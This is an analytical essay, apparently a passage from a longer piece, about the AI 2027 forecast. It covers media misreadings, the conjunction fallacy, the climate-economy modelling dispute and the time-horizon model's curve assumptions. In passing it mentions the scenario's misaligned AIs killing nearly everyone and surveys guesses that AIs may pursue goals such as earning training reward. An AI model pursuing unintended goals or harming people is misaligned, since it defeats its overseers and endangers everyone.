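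On 22 November 2025, nearly eight months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a notice to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they do not know exactly when AGI will be built, and that at publication 2027 was their most likely year but their medians were somewhat later.

The misunderstandings continued. At the end of December the group released a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported that the authors had changed their minds. In its January 2026 clarification, the AI Futures Project sorted the errors in this coverage into three kinds:

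- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident of reaching a milestone such as AGI in 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode with the new model's result, which came from median settings. The Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median.
- The same four papers treated the new model's default display as Kokotajlo's view, though it used Lifland's settings.

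Inc's headline said that an expert had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". In the scenario, the AIs kill people in 2030, and only in one of the two endings. Lifland told AXRP that he put the chance that a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with its makers') would kill everyone at less than 50%, and that many of the authors had put it close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

Comparing a mode with a median also made the authors' change in forecast look larger than it was. Lifland said on the same podcast that the most likely year had moved only to around 2028 or 2029.

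### Careless readers or a misleading title?

One view is that readers ignore caveats no matter how many there are. AI 2027's front page described the scenario as one of many possible futures, and two later boxes explained that the authors' uncertainty grew as the story went on. Lifland told AXRP that they wrote a second ending partly because a single one might have made them seem more certain than they were. When Lifland asked the critic in *Comments on AI 2027* why the scenario had seemed confident, he mentioned a popular YouTuber who had joked that the authors were adding caveats everywhere. The critic then withdrew the word "confident" and said the problem was the precision of highlighting a single story about a single year.

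The other view is that a date in the title makes the error more likely. People repeat a title in headlines and messages without the boxes and footnotes. The authors' medians were in a table in the timelines supplement, which few people opened. The AI Futures Project accepts some of this criticism. It calls comparing the mode with the median wrong "but tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Lifland told AXRP that the name had contributed to people focusing on dates more than the team had expected. He also thought that many readers had moved in the right direction, towards believing that AGI could come soon.

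The second view better explains the confusion about the date. Readers saw the title and the phrase "best guess", but no equally prominent statement that most of the authors expected a later year. Journalists were more to blame for mixing up Kokotajlo's and Lifland's settings, since a note at the top left of the page identified whose settings were shown. Even there, the group made Kokotajlo's settings the default, a remedy that did not depend on careful reading.

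Removing the date would have made *AI 2027* less precise. Another participant in *Comments on AI 2027* argued that a precise story is useful even to people who do not believe it, because they can reuse its parts when they think about other futures. But most of that precision is in the story's events, which *AI 2027* could have kept under a title without a year.

### How belief spreads through a story

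Readers can also misjudge how likely the whole story is. A story can never be more probable than any one of its steps, but people often judge as if it could. Tversky and Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, yet 85% of the students chose it.

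Another of their experiments is closer to AI forecasting. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, they asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, about events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding the invasion made the outcome less probable, but it also supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

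Later researchers questioned how general the fallacy is. Some argued that people given both options about Linda take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, so their answer is not a mistake. When Fiedler (1988) asked how many of 100 women like Linda would fit each description, the share of people who made the error fell from a large majority to about a fifth. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found that fewer people made it when a correct answer earned them money, and far fewer when they could discuss it in groups of three. But Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), a joint project by researchers on opposite sides of the dispute, found that asking about frequencies does not always remove the effect.

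These objections are weaker for the Istanbul result. Each analyst saw only one version, so nobody could have read the shorter statement as excluding the longer one. Scenario readers are in a similar position, since they see the full story without a bare version to compare it with. They also usually read alone, with no money at stake. Still, the Istanbul estimates were all below 1%, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large for a 70-page story about AI.

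A story can remain unlikely even when one of its steps is well supported. If a story has five independent steps, each 70% likely, the chance that all five happen is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If an excellent appendix raises the probability of one step to 90%, the chance of the whole story becomes 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 22%. Certainty about that step would raise it only to 24%.

If the appendix instead makes a reader trust the entire story more, so that each of the five steps seems 90% likely, the reader's estimate for the whole story becomes 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That is a rise of 42 points, of which the appendix justifies about 5. The other 37 come from unearned authority, even though the appendix is sound and the reader has understood it correctly.

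The steps of a real scenario are not independent, but the arithmetic is the same if each 70% is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. Believing in one step can reasonably make a reader more confident in a later one. The committee in AI 2027 votes on slowing down only because a company has very capable AI, so evidence that such AI is coming also makes a vote more likely, though it doesn't favor any particular result.

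A low probability for the whole story is not a reason to avoid writing it, because every detailed account of the future is improbable, including the one that will come true. Choosing the most likely event at every point would not help. As Lifland explained to AXRP, if something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a story built only from the most likely outcomes will never include it. Over two years, the chance of at least one such event is about 52%, so that story would understate how eventful the period is likely to be. Readers need a way to tell how likely each part is and which of those estimates come from data.

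### Which steps have numbers behind them

In AI 2027 the support becomes thinner as the story moves from computers to politics. The main steps compare as follows:

| Step in the story | Support the authors offer |
|---|---|
| AIs trained with 1,000 times GPT-4's computing power | Models of chip production and of how companies use the chips |
| A superhuman coder in 2027 | A simulation that combines measured trends with judgement |
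| Superintelligence about a year later | A calculation from estimated research times and speed-ups |
| Theft of the leading company's model | Estimated timelines for how well companies protect models and secrets |
| AIs with goals that nobody intended | Arguments and the authors' personal guesses |
| A committee vote on slowing down | No supplement |
| A deal between the United States and China | No supplement |
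| A rapid build-up of robots and factories | No supplement |
| The killing of nearly everyone in 2030 | No supplement |

The authors may have considered a step even if the supplements leave it out. The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments. These exercises can reveal moves that the authors had overlooked, but 25 of them cannot establish how often real officials would make those moves. Some details received less thought. Asked why the AIs wait two years after becoming superintelligent before they kill people, Lifland told AXRP that the team had not thought much about the exact timing.

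The team called all five supplements forecasts, which hides some of these differences. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) sets out the case for and against six kinds of goal that an advanced AI might acquire, and ends with a table of what Kokotajlo calls rough guesses. Three of the authors estimated the chance that each kind would feature prominently in the AI's behaviour. For the goal of earning reward in training, Kokotajlo said 50%, Lifland 20% and Thomas Larsen 5%. Kokotajlo writes that the authors are extremely uncertain, and readers who open the document can see that three people with the same information disagreed by a factor of ten. Someone who sees only the title in a list has no reason to trust it less than the forecast of chip production.

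Not all the authors were convinced by every step either. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander admitted that he was sceptical of the story's very fast build-up of robots and factories. But he wrote that he had only vague reasons for doubt and that the other forecasters had "done their homework".

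## What does the dispute over climate-economy models show?

Economists have argued for more than a decade about whether an elaborate model built on guesses is any better than an admitted guess. The dispute concerns integrated assessment models, computer models that combine climate and economics to estimate the costs of warming and of policy. Governments have used these models to put a price on carbon dioxide, so errors in them can affect fuel standards and coal mines as well as people's beliefs. Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the harshest critics, makes a complaint close to the one titotal later made about AI 2027.

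### How a model prices a ton of carbon dioxide

The social cost of carbon is the total harm, now and in the future, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. A tax of that size would make polluters pay for the damage they cause.

To estimate the social cost of carbon, a modeller projects emissions from economic growth, then works out how much carbon dioxide will build up in the air, how much the planet will warm, and how much output the warming will destroy. The damage function is the equation for that last step. The modeller runs the model twice, the second time with extra emissions in one year, and compares how much people can consume in every later year. The modeller then adds up the differences and divides the total by the extra tons emitted.

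Before adding up the differences, the modeller has to decide how much a loss in the distant future counts today. A common formula sets this discount rate at δ + ηg, where g is the growth of consumption per person, η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and δ is how much less we value welfare simply because it comes later. William Nordhaus, who built one of the first of these models, chose δ = 1.5% and η = 2 to match market data, which gives a discount rate of 5.5% if growth is 2% a year. Nicholas Stern, citing ethical arguments, set δ close to zero and η at 1, which gives about 2% for the same growth. At Nordhaus's rate, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as about $5 today, compared with about $138 at Stern's.

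The American government set up a working group in 2009 to produce an official figure for the social cost of carbon. Metcalf and Stock (2017) report in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* that the group ran three models under five sets of assumptions about growth and emissions. It drew 10,000 random values for climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. That made 150,000 runs for each of three discount rates. In the group's 2016 update, the average cost of a ton emitted in 2020 was $12 at a discount rate of 5%, $42 at 3% and $62 at 2.5%. Agencies used the 3% figure as the central estimate.

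### Pindyck's case

*Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2013) called the models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis" and objected to how much freedom the modeller has. Nordhaus's analysis implied a social cost of carbon of about $20 or less and Stern's implied more than $200, but Pindyck argued that swapping their inputs would have made Nordhaus's estimate high and Stern's low. Economists can defend both men's discount rates, so a modeller who already favours a strict or a lenient policy can pick the rate that supports it. *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck 2015), a working paper that became a journal article in 2017, went further, arguing that choosing a discount rate nearly settles the social cost of carbon and that the model is "almost a distraction".

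The choice of model and the quality of its damage function did matter. Metcalf and Stock found the differences between the government's three models striking, with one giving consistently lower damages. At a constant discount rate of 3%, the official social cost of carbon for 2020 rose from $26 in the 2010 report to $42 in the 2016 update, partly because the modellers had revised their damage functions and added sea-level rise.

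Pindyck's criticism of the damage functions is harder to answer. In Nordhaus's model, warming of T degrees multiplies the world's output by 1/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²). No economic theory implies that shape, and nobody has data on how an economy fares in the decades after 5°C of warming. Studies of weather and output cover short periods and small changes in temperature. Modellers therefore chose parameters that gave losses most people found reasonable, typically 1% or 2% of output at 2°C and 2% to 4% at 3°C or 4°C. Nordhaus cited an IPCC statement that 4°C of warming could reduce output by 1% to 5%. But Pindyck noticed that the IPCC had taken that range from its own survey of several integrated assessment models, so it reflected other modellers' choices rather than measurements.

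The curves also provide little information about catastrophe, because modellers fitted them to small losses at moderate warming. Pindyck thinks catastrophe should be the main consideration. He argues that unless the discount rate is very low, the most likely outcomes do too little damage in present-value terms to justify strict policy, so the case for strict policy depends on the small chance of a far worse outcome.

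Pindyck thinks the number and complexity of the equations give these guesses a "veneer of scientific legitimacy". He compares integrated assessment models to the Limits to Growth models of the early 1970s, which attached growth rates to a simple and economically mistaken argument about running out of resources. People trusted those earlier models, he says, partly because solving them took a computer. He considers integrated assessment models better because their developers try to use climate science and economics, but he says that developers and users have oversold them.

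Pindyck doesn't measure how much policymakers trusted the models. Metcalf and Stock wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, the social cost of carbon had never been the deciding factor in a major regulation. The models could still have lent unearned authority, but this suggests that officials were less swayed by them than Pindyck feared.

### Random draws from a guessed equation

Some modellers use Monte Carlo simulation to address the uncertainty. Pindyck argues that this cannot help when the equation itself is a guess.

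Suppose two modellers agree that 3°C of warming would reduce output by 2%. One uses a quadratic damage function, 1/(1 + aT²), and the other a cubic one, 1/(1 + bT³). Each sets the parameter, a or b, to match that estimate.

| Warming | Loss with the quadratic | Loss with the cubic |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 3°C | 2% | 2% |
| 6°C | 7.5% | 14% |

At 2°C the curves differ by only 0.3 percentage points, so they would be hard to distinguish using economic data from a mildly warmer world, but at 6°C the loss on one curve is nearly twice the loss on the other.

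Suppose the first modeller admits that the 2% is uncertain and, for each run, draws the loss at 3°C at random from between 1% and 3%. The quadratic then gives losses of between 4% and 11% at 6°C. Every run falls short of the other modeller's 14%, however many runs there are, because the spread reflects doubt about one parameter but not about the shape of the curve.

The ranges are also guesses. In earlier work, Pindyck compared three plausible probability distributions for future warming with the same average and variance, and they implied very different amounts that society should pay to avoid the warming. He concludes that simulating an invented relationship between two things cannot make up for not understanding how one affects the other.

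A modeller could also pick the equation at random, using the quadratic in half the runs and the cubic in the other half. Losses at 6°C in the example would then range from 4% to 20%, which better reflects the uncertainty about the equation. But the modeller still has to choose which curves to include and how much weight to give each, as Lifland did when he gave exponential and superexponential growth 45% each.

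We learn something about the model from such an exercise, although Pindyck says it teaches us nothing. In the example, the shape of the curve matters about as much as the disputed loss at 3°C, and a modeller who had argued only about the 2% would have missed this. Pindyck himself values the early models for this kind of use, because they helped economists think consistently about how emissions, temperature and output are connected. He doesn't object to Nordhaus using his own model to teach, but he does object when people treat the models' final numbers as a forecast.

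### Why regulators want a number anyway

Metcalf and Stock start from what government agencies have to do. In 2006 the American agency that sets fuel-economy standards issued a rule that counted no benefit from lower greenhouse gas emissions, because it considered the estimates too uncertain. An appeals court sent the rule back in 2008. The judges accepted that there was a range of values, but held that the value of cutting emissions was "certainly not zero".

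The agency then proposed $7 a ton, the average of a $14 estimate for the whole world and zero for the United States alone. Within months it recommended $33 for the world and $2 for the country. That same year the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used global values of $40 and $68, based on the same researcher's survey of estimates. Without an agreed model, agencies used zero until a court stopped them and then each worked out its own numbers, so the lack of a model did not make them more modest about what they knew.

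Metcalf and Stock therefore judge a method for setting the figure by whether it uses the best available science, states the uncertainty, and lets outsiders understand, repeat and review the work. They also want it to show where better evidence would help most, and to withstand political pressure and a court challenge. They think the working group did reasonably well, but wanted it to have a fixed schedule for updates and regular outside review. They agree with Pindyck that the uncertainty about damages, catastrophes and discounting will last, but they would keep the models because policymakers need a number in the meantime and because they expect new research to improve the models and narrow the range of estimates.

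John Weyant defended the models' contributions in the same 2017 symposium. As Metcalf and Stock summarise him, the wide range of results comes more from gaps in scientific and economic knowledge than from flaws in the models, and modellers need to report that range better. Pindyck could accept most of this, since he also thinks the knowledge is missing. He worries that a large model hides the gap from people who use its results.

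The research institute Resources for the Future replied that the models' simplifications are plainly visible and that the government published results for several discount rates. It also pointed to the end of Pindyck's 2013 article. There, after calling the models nearly useless, he reports with apparent sympathy the argument for starting with a carbon tax at the government's figure and adjusting it as knowledge improves. Opponents of climate policy had quoted the opening of his abstract, where he says we learn "very little" from the models, but left out this conclusion. They treated his criticism of the models' false precision as evidence that climate damage was small, although he thinks it could be catastrophic.

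The institute's defence is weaker on catastrophe. It says that leaving most catastrophic outcomes out of the number is no problem as long as the people who use it understand the omission, but the dispute is about whether they do.

### Would expert opinion do better?

Pindyck would replace the large models with expert opinion and a calculation short enough for anyone to follow. Experts would name a few catastrophic outcomes and estimate how likely each is. In his example, the world faces a 20% chance of losing 10% of its output 50 years from now, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing half. The experts would also estimate how far emissions must fall to prevent these outcomes. Dividing the present value of the avoided losses by the tons of emissions avoided gives a social cost of carbon.

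His own objections apply to much of this. The expected loss in his example is 7.5% of output. At Nordhaus's discount rate, a loss of that size in 50 years counts as about 0.5% of output today, and at Stern's about 2.8%, so the discount rate still changes the answer more than fivefold. Raising the chance of the worst outcome from 5% to 10% would increase the expected loss by a third, and no data could show which figure is right. An expert who wanted a high or low number could get one as easily as a modeller can.

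The proposal does better on two of Pindyck's complaints. It focuses on catastrophe, and it doesn't give a false impression of scientific precision, because anyone can see that the probabilities are opinions and try different ones. Pindyck admits that the method would inspire less awe than a large model, and says that this is the point.

Metcalf and Stock doubt that a panel of experts could meet their standards. Pindyck wrote in his 2015 paper that it is fine for experts to base their opinions on integrated assessment models, so Metcalf and Stock are wrong to suppose that he would forbid this and thereby exclude many of the people who know most. Their other objections are stronger. Governments tend to balance a panel by political viewpoint, and a second panel might reach a different number without anyone being able to find out why. A panel that considered only catastrophes would also ignore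 the ordinary costs of warming, which will fall heavily on poor countries.

Pindyck expected experts to agree fairly easily on a range of answers. A more recent report, *Recalibrating climate risk*, gives reason to doubt this. It proposes a damage function calibrated to expert judgement, and finds that estimates at 3°C of warming can vary fourteen-fold and that more data alone will not remove this uncertainty. One range it suggests reporting for 3°C is losses of 44% to 88%, while the older models estimated a few per cent. Asking experts avoids the false appearance of scientific authority, but the size of the losses remains unknown.

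### A damage function estimated from data

Metcalf and Stock hoped that research on real weather and economies would gradually replace the guessed curves. Central banks took up such research through the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors that publishes climate scenarios. Banks and supervisors use the scenarios to examine how warming might affect the financial system. The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Canada used an early version of them in their stress tests, according to Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*.

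In November 2024 the network replaced its damage function, which was based on a 2020 paper by Kalkuhl and Wenz, according to ABN AMRO's *New NGFS scenarios*. The new one came from a paper that Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) had published in *Nature* that April. They used records from regions within countries to estimate how economic growth responds to temperature, rainfall and daily swings in the weather, and how long the effects last. They projected that by mid-century incomes would be 19% lower than without further climate change, at a cost of $38 trillion a year.

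NGFS (2024) presented the new function as integrating the latest scientific evidence. According to Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions*, the network's estimated losses tripled, to 15% of world output by 2050 and 30% by 2100.

In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques of the paper, which had projected a 62% loss of output by 2100, about three times as much as similar earlier studies (Retraction Watch, 2025). Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang showed that faulty economic data for Uzbekistan from 1995 to 1999 had disproportionately influenced the results. Without Uzbekistan, the estimate was close to those of the earlier studies. Christof Schötz argued that the team had treated regions as more independent of each other than they are, and that with a proper correction the results would no longer be statistically significant.

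The team broadly accepted both points, corrected the data and changed the method. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) gives the new estimates as a 17% loss by mid-century and an annual cost of $32 trillion. St. John's *Researchers slightly lower study's estimate of drop in global income* (2025) reports that the team also lowered, from 99% to 91%, the chance that by mid-century repairing the damage would cost more than building resilience to it.

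The authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) explains that *Nature* had decided the changes went beyond a correction, and that the team planned to submit a new version for peer review. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved his objection, because it still ignored strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. The authors replied that correlations weaken with distance.

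Kotz told St. John that the heart of the study was unchanged, but the team had changed its method as well as the data, so the small fall from 19% to 17% doesn't show that the error was harmless. If a few years of figures from one small economy could change the estimate for 2100 so much, the original 99% was much too confident, even if 17% turns out to be right. Other work does suggest that the damage will be large. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* reports that the institute's own estimates, which use different data, are of the same order of magnitude. It also criticizes the use of the retraction to discredit climate economics as a whole.

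### How the correction reached users

Central banks adopted the estimate less than seven months after *Nature* published it, and the critiques came out nine months after that. NGFS then posted a notice on its website telling users that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to take it into account and reminded them that the scenarios "are not forecasts". A separate note (NGFS, 2025) listed the outputs that depended on the paper. The network also set up an independent scientific committee and promised new long-term scenarios by the end of 2026. In late October, the new scenarios were not among the latest entries on the NGFS publications page.

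People disagree about whether the correction was quick. Roger Pielke Jr., a critic of the paper, says in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* (2025) that *Nature* had known about the paper's flaws for more than 18 months. The EDHEC institute sees the episode as an example of good science, in which openness made the correction possible.

This episode supports the defenders of explicit models on one point. Kotz and his colleagues had estimated their function from records that others could examine, so critics could remove one country and see how the results changed. Nobody could have found such a mistake in the old quadratic curve, because there were no records behind it. But openness did not protect people who used the scenarios before the error was found. The network's documents had described limitations of the new estimates from the start, and peer reviewers had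 missed the faulty data. Most users had no practical way to find the error. They reasonably relied on *Nature* and the central banks, so much of the estimate's unearned authority probably came from those institutions rather than from its equations.

Estimating climate damage from data has not ended the uncertainty either. *Comprehensive national climate damage assessments framework applied to the UK*, a paper from the London School of Economics, still describes existing estimates as "fragmented, incomplete and deeply uncertain".

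### The American figure in 2026

In the United States, the government has gone back to making large claims that leave out climate damage. In 2026 the Trump administration ended greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks, and officials said this would save Americans over $1.3 trillion. *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’* (McDonald, 2026) reports that this figure includes none of the standards' benefits. By one of the EPA's own calculations, the repeal could cost billions. Modelling in Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (August 2026) puts the cost at more than $700 billion over about 25 years.

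A total that omits the benefits sets the harm from each ton of carbon dioxide at zero, the value that the appeals court rejected in 2008. This is a problem for both sides of the older dispute. Pindyck hoped that people would be more honest about their ignorance without the models, but $1.3 trillion also looks impressive, and it rests on an unstated assumption much cruder than any damage function. Metcalf and Stock hoped that a documented process would make the figure credible enough to last, but a later government still advertised a total that ignored it.

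### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI forecasters, like climate-economy modellers, fit a curve to the range they can measure and then rely on it far outside that range, where its shape determines much of the answer. A Monte Carlo simulation of AI progress can be as misleading about its uncertainty as one of climate damage. In both fields, the parts that matter most can be the hardest to model. The climate models are of little use for assessing catastrophe, and the supplements to AI 2027 do not model how governments and company boards will behave.

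Pindyck's most striking example does not apply to forecasts of AI progress. Nordhaus and Stern could agree on every fact about the climate and still disagree tenfold about the price of carbon, because the discount rate is partly an ethical choice. Forecasting the date of the first superhuman coder involves no such choice. Forecasters may have to guess the parameters, but they are guessing about matters of fact, and they will know within years whether the date was right, whereas nobody will be able to check a damage function at 6°C unless the world warms that much.

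Climate modellers also have advantages that AI forecasters lack. They can draw on physics for at least the first half of their calculation. The American government averaged three models from separate developers, and a journal could formally withdraw a faulty estimate, whereas a group that publishes a forecast on its own website decides for itself whether to correct it. On the other hand, a forecaster who thinks the evidence is too thin can decline to give a date for AGI, because no court requires one, while an agency that has to weigh the costs and benefits of a fuel standard has less freedom to decline.

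AI scenarios also differ from climate-economy models in that they surround a modeled number with a story. The social cost of carbon reaches lawyers and officials as a price per ton, without a story. They may trust that price too much, but the climate dispute cannot show whether modeling one quantity also makes people believe the invented events around it.

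## How much of an AI timelines model's result is put in by hand?

In AI 2027's time-horizon model, as with a climate damage function, much of the result comes from a curve whose shape the modellers chose. Lifland and Jurkovic took one of the model's main inputs directly from a measurement and set the others by judgement, sometimes guided by data. The core of the model is a short calculation, so it is easy to work out how much each choice affects the result.

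### The inputs

The model counts how many times the time horizon must double before an AI is a superhuman coder, then estimates how long those doublings will take. It uses the horizon for an 80% success rate, which is shorter than METR's better-known 50% figure. The table gives Lifland's values from April 2025, with brackets showing the ranges he thought 80% likely to contain the true value.

| Input | Lifland's value | Where it came from |
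|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the start | 15 minutes | METR's measurement of the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Length of the first doubling | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judgement between several measured trends |
| Shape of growth | Exponential 45%, superexponential 45%, slowing 10% | Judgement |
| Change in length from one doubling to the next | 10% | Judgement |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | Judgement |
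| Time to make the AI cheap and fast enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Judgement informed by past price falls |
| Lead of companies' private models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Judgement |
| Speed-up of algorithm research from a superhuman coder | 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) | Judgement |

Lifland set the required horizon at 10 years, or 20,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year. He first guessed that an AI able to do six-month projects in a real company could automate its coding. He then raised the requirement because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people whose times METR recorded were often new to the code. Jurkovic pointed out that those people scored a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might outperform humans at many coding tasks quite early. He chose 1.5 months, about 80 times shorter than Lifland's figure, although both men had the same data.

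Lifland told AXRP that he gave superexponential growth the same weight as exponential growth. He thought growth should probably be superexponential, but he wasn't sure there was much empirical support for that, and other people disagreed. He now gives superexponential growth a weight of 90%.

The last input in the table makes AI speed up its own development. In the model, half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from computing power, and AI speeds up only the algorithms. If a superhuman coder makes algorithm research 8.5 times as fast, overall progress becomes (8.5 + 1) / 2 = 4.75 times as fast. Some of that gain arrives earlier, as the simulated AI approaches the milestone. Even the runs labelled "exponential" therefore speed up in calendar time, and titotal considers the label misleading. The modellers kept it but added a note that it describes growth before AI helps with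 the research.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Leaving that feedback aside, suppose the first doubling takes T₀ months and each later doubling takes a fraction a less time than the one before. The second doubling then takes T₀(1 − a), the third takes T₀(1 − a)², and n doublings take

T₀ × [1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … + (1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹] = T₀ × [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] / a

As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time approaches T₀/a and never exceeds it, however many doublings there are. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the limit is 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. The formula has no sensible value after that. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon for 2030, the answer was a complex number.

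Going from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours takes about 16.3 doublings. These take 73 months under exponential growth and 37 months under the superexponential curve.

The limit T₀/a does not depend on where the horizon starts. Suppose the best AI of early 2025 could do only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds. It would need about 52 doublings to reach the 10-year horizon, but the later ones would be so short that it would get there in about 45 months, only 8 months later than an AI that started at 15 minutes. Exponential growth from 15 nanoseconds would take 234 months. titotal reports that a Reddit user tried this starting point in the full simulation. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

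The same formula shows what happens when one input changes and the others stay the same:

| Change to the inputs | Months, superexponential | Months, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 73 |
| Start at 15 nanoseconds | 45 | 234 |
| Required horizon of 1 month | 28 | 42 |
| Required horizon of 1,200 years | 41 | 104 |
| First doubling of 2.5 months | 21 | 41 |
| First doubling of 9 months | 74 | 147 |
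| Each doubling 5% shorter | 51 | – |
| Each doubling 15% shorter | 28 | – |

Lifland's range for the required horizon looks extremely cautious, since its top is about 15,000 times its bottom. Moving from the bottom to the top changes the forecast date by about five years in an exponential run, but by 13 months in a superexponential one. The 80-fold disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic changes the superexponential date by only about 8 months. A reader who sees "1,200 years" in a list of inputs could easily assume that the forecast allows for far more uncertainty than it does.

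The two inputs that set the pace, the length of the first doubling and the 10% reduction in each later one, matter much more. Data constrain the length of the first doubling. The two main trends that METR measured, with doubling times of 3.5 and 7 months, would give results of 29 and 57 months. The 10% reduction has much less support. Titotal called it seemingly arbitrary and objected that the original model gave it no range, but also found a remark elsewhere in AI 2027 that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. Each of those steps is roughly six doublings, and six 10% reductions bring the doubling time to 53% of its earlier length (0.9⁶ = 0.53), which is consistent with that remark.

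According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland later tested the number by estimating how hard various steps would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. His answers for tasks of hours to weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last, and those for weeks to years implied about 30%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after 64 months at a constant 7%, or after 15 months at a constant 30%. He chose 8% for the next model, partly because 30% fitted past data badly.

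In May 2025 he gave the reduction a range, which moved the median by only one month, according to Lifland and Jurkovic's appendix. The parameter can still matter, because a range that extends on both sides of the old value can leave the median almost unchanged while making very early and very late dates more likely.

### Is the nanosecond test fair?

The AI Futures Project replies that the test changes one input but wrongly leaves another fixed. It argues that the pace of doubling depends on how capable AIs are, not on the date. If an AI's horizon starts at 15 nanoseconds, the doublings should therefore be much slower at first and reach the 4.5-month pace only when the horizon has grown to 15 minutes. Under that rule, the first doubling would take about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years.

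This answers the extreme case, which nobody thinks is realistic, but a milder case is harder to answer. Suppose METR had measured 7.5 minutes instead of 15. Lifland and Jurkovic took the pace from the slope of METR's trend, so they might well have kept the first doubling at 4.5 months, and the superexponential date would have moved by less than four weeks. If they had instead slowed the first doubling to 5 months, as recommended in the reply, the date would have moved by 5 months. How much the one directly measured input matters therefore depends on a judgement that was not in the code.

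### Why the horizon might grow faster and faster

The modellers argue for the curve mainly from the definition of the horizon. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because no task would be long enough to bring its success rate below 80%. An exponential never becomes infinite, so if such an AI ever arrives, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. METR's researchers made this argument when they introduced the measure.

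Titotal objects that an infinite horizon, taken literally, means a task that would take a person infinite time to finish. The AI Futures Project has the stronger argument here, since its definition requires only that the AI keep succeeding however long the task is. But its case was weaker when the model came out. A footnote in the original supplement expressed doubt that AIs would ever have infinite horizons, because longer tasks give them more chances to fail.

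Even if one accepts the argument, it does not supply a date or a rate. The group concedes that the horizon could grow exponentially until it reached a year and then shoot upwards, but considers such an abrupt change unlikely. Lifland told AXRP that the method's two biggest limitations are that the shape of the curve is very hard to set and that people disagree widely about the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

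The group's other argument is that moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires new knowledge, while moving from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly require being a little better at planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, skills that help with almost any long project. Titotal expects the opposite for language models, which learn from examples, because there are far more tutorials for week-long jobs than for year-long ones. Neither side has measured the difficulty of such tasks. Lifland's own intuition is that the acceleration becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, so by his account the curve is too aggressive in the early doublings.

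### Curves that fit the same data

Past measurements could in principle decide between the shapes, but titotal had only 11 data points. Titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, and the two matched the data almost equally well. One curve gave an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

Titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points to trust. Using Lifland's required horizon, they gave these dates for a superhuman coder:

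- mid-2026, if each doubling takes 20% less time than the last
- the end of 2026, on AI 2027's superexponential curve with Jurkovic's other settings
- mid-2029, if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continues at a constant rate
- mid-2031, on a gently accelerating curve fitted to all the data
- 2035, if METR's long-run exponential continues
- never, if progress levels off at a horizon of about 10 hours

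Titotal endorses none of the six curves. The AI Futures Project liked the exercise and agreed with its point, so the choice of curve depends on the conceptual arguments. The group says it gives those arguments more weight than the recent speed-up in the data.

Another way to check a curve is a backcast, which means running the model backwards to see whether it reproduces what has already happened. Lifland and Jurkovic had not run one before publication. When titotal did, the superexponential curve did not match the horizons of earlier AIs. The model also implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithm research by only 3% to 30%.

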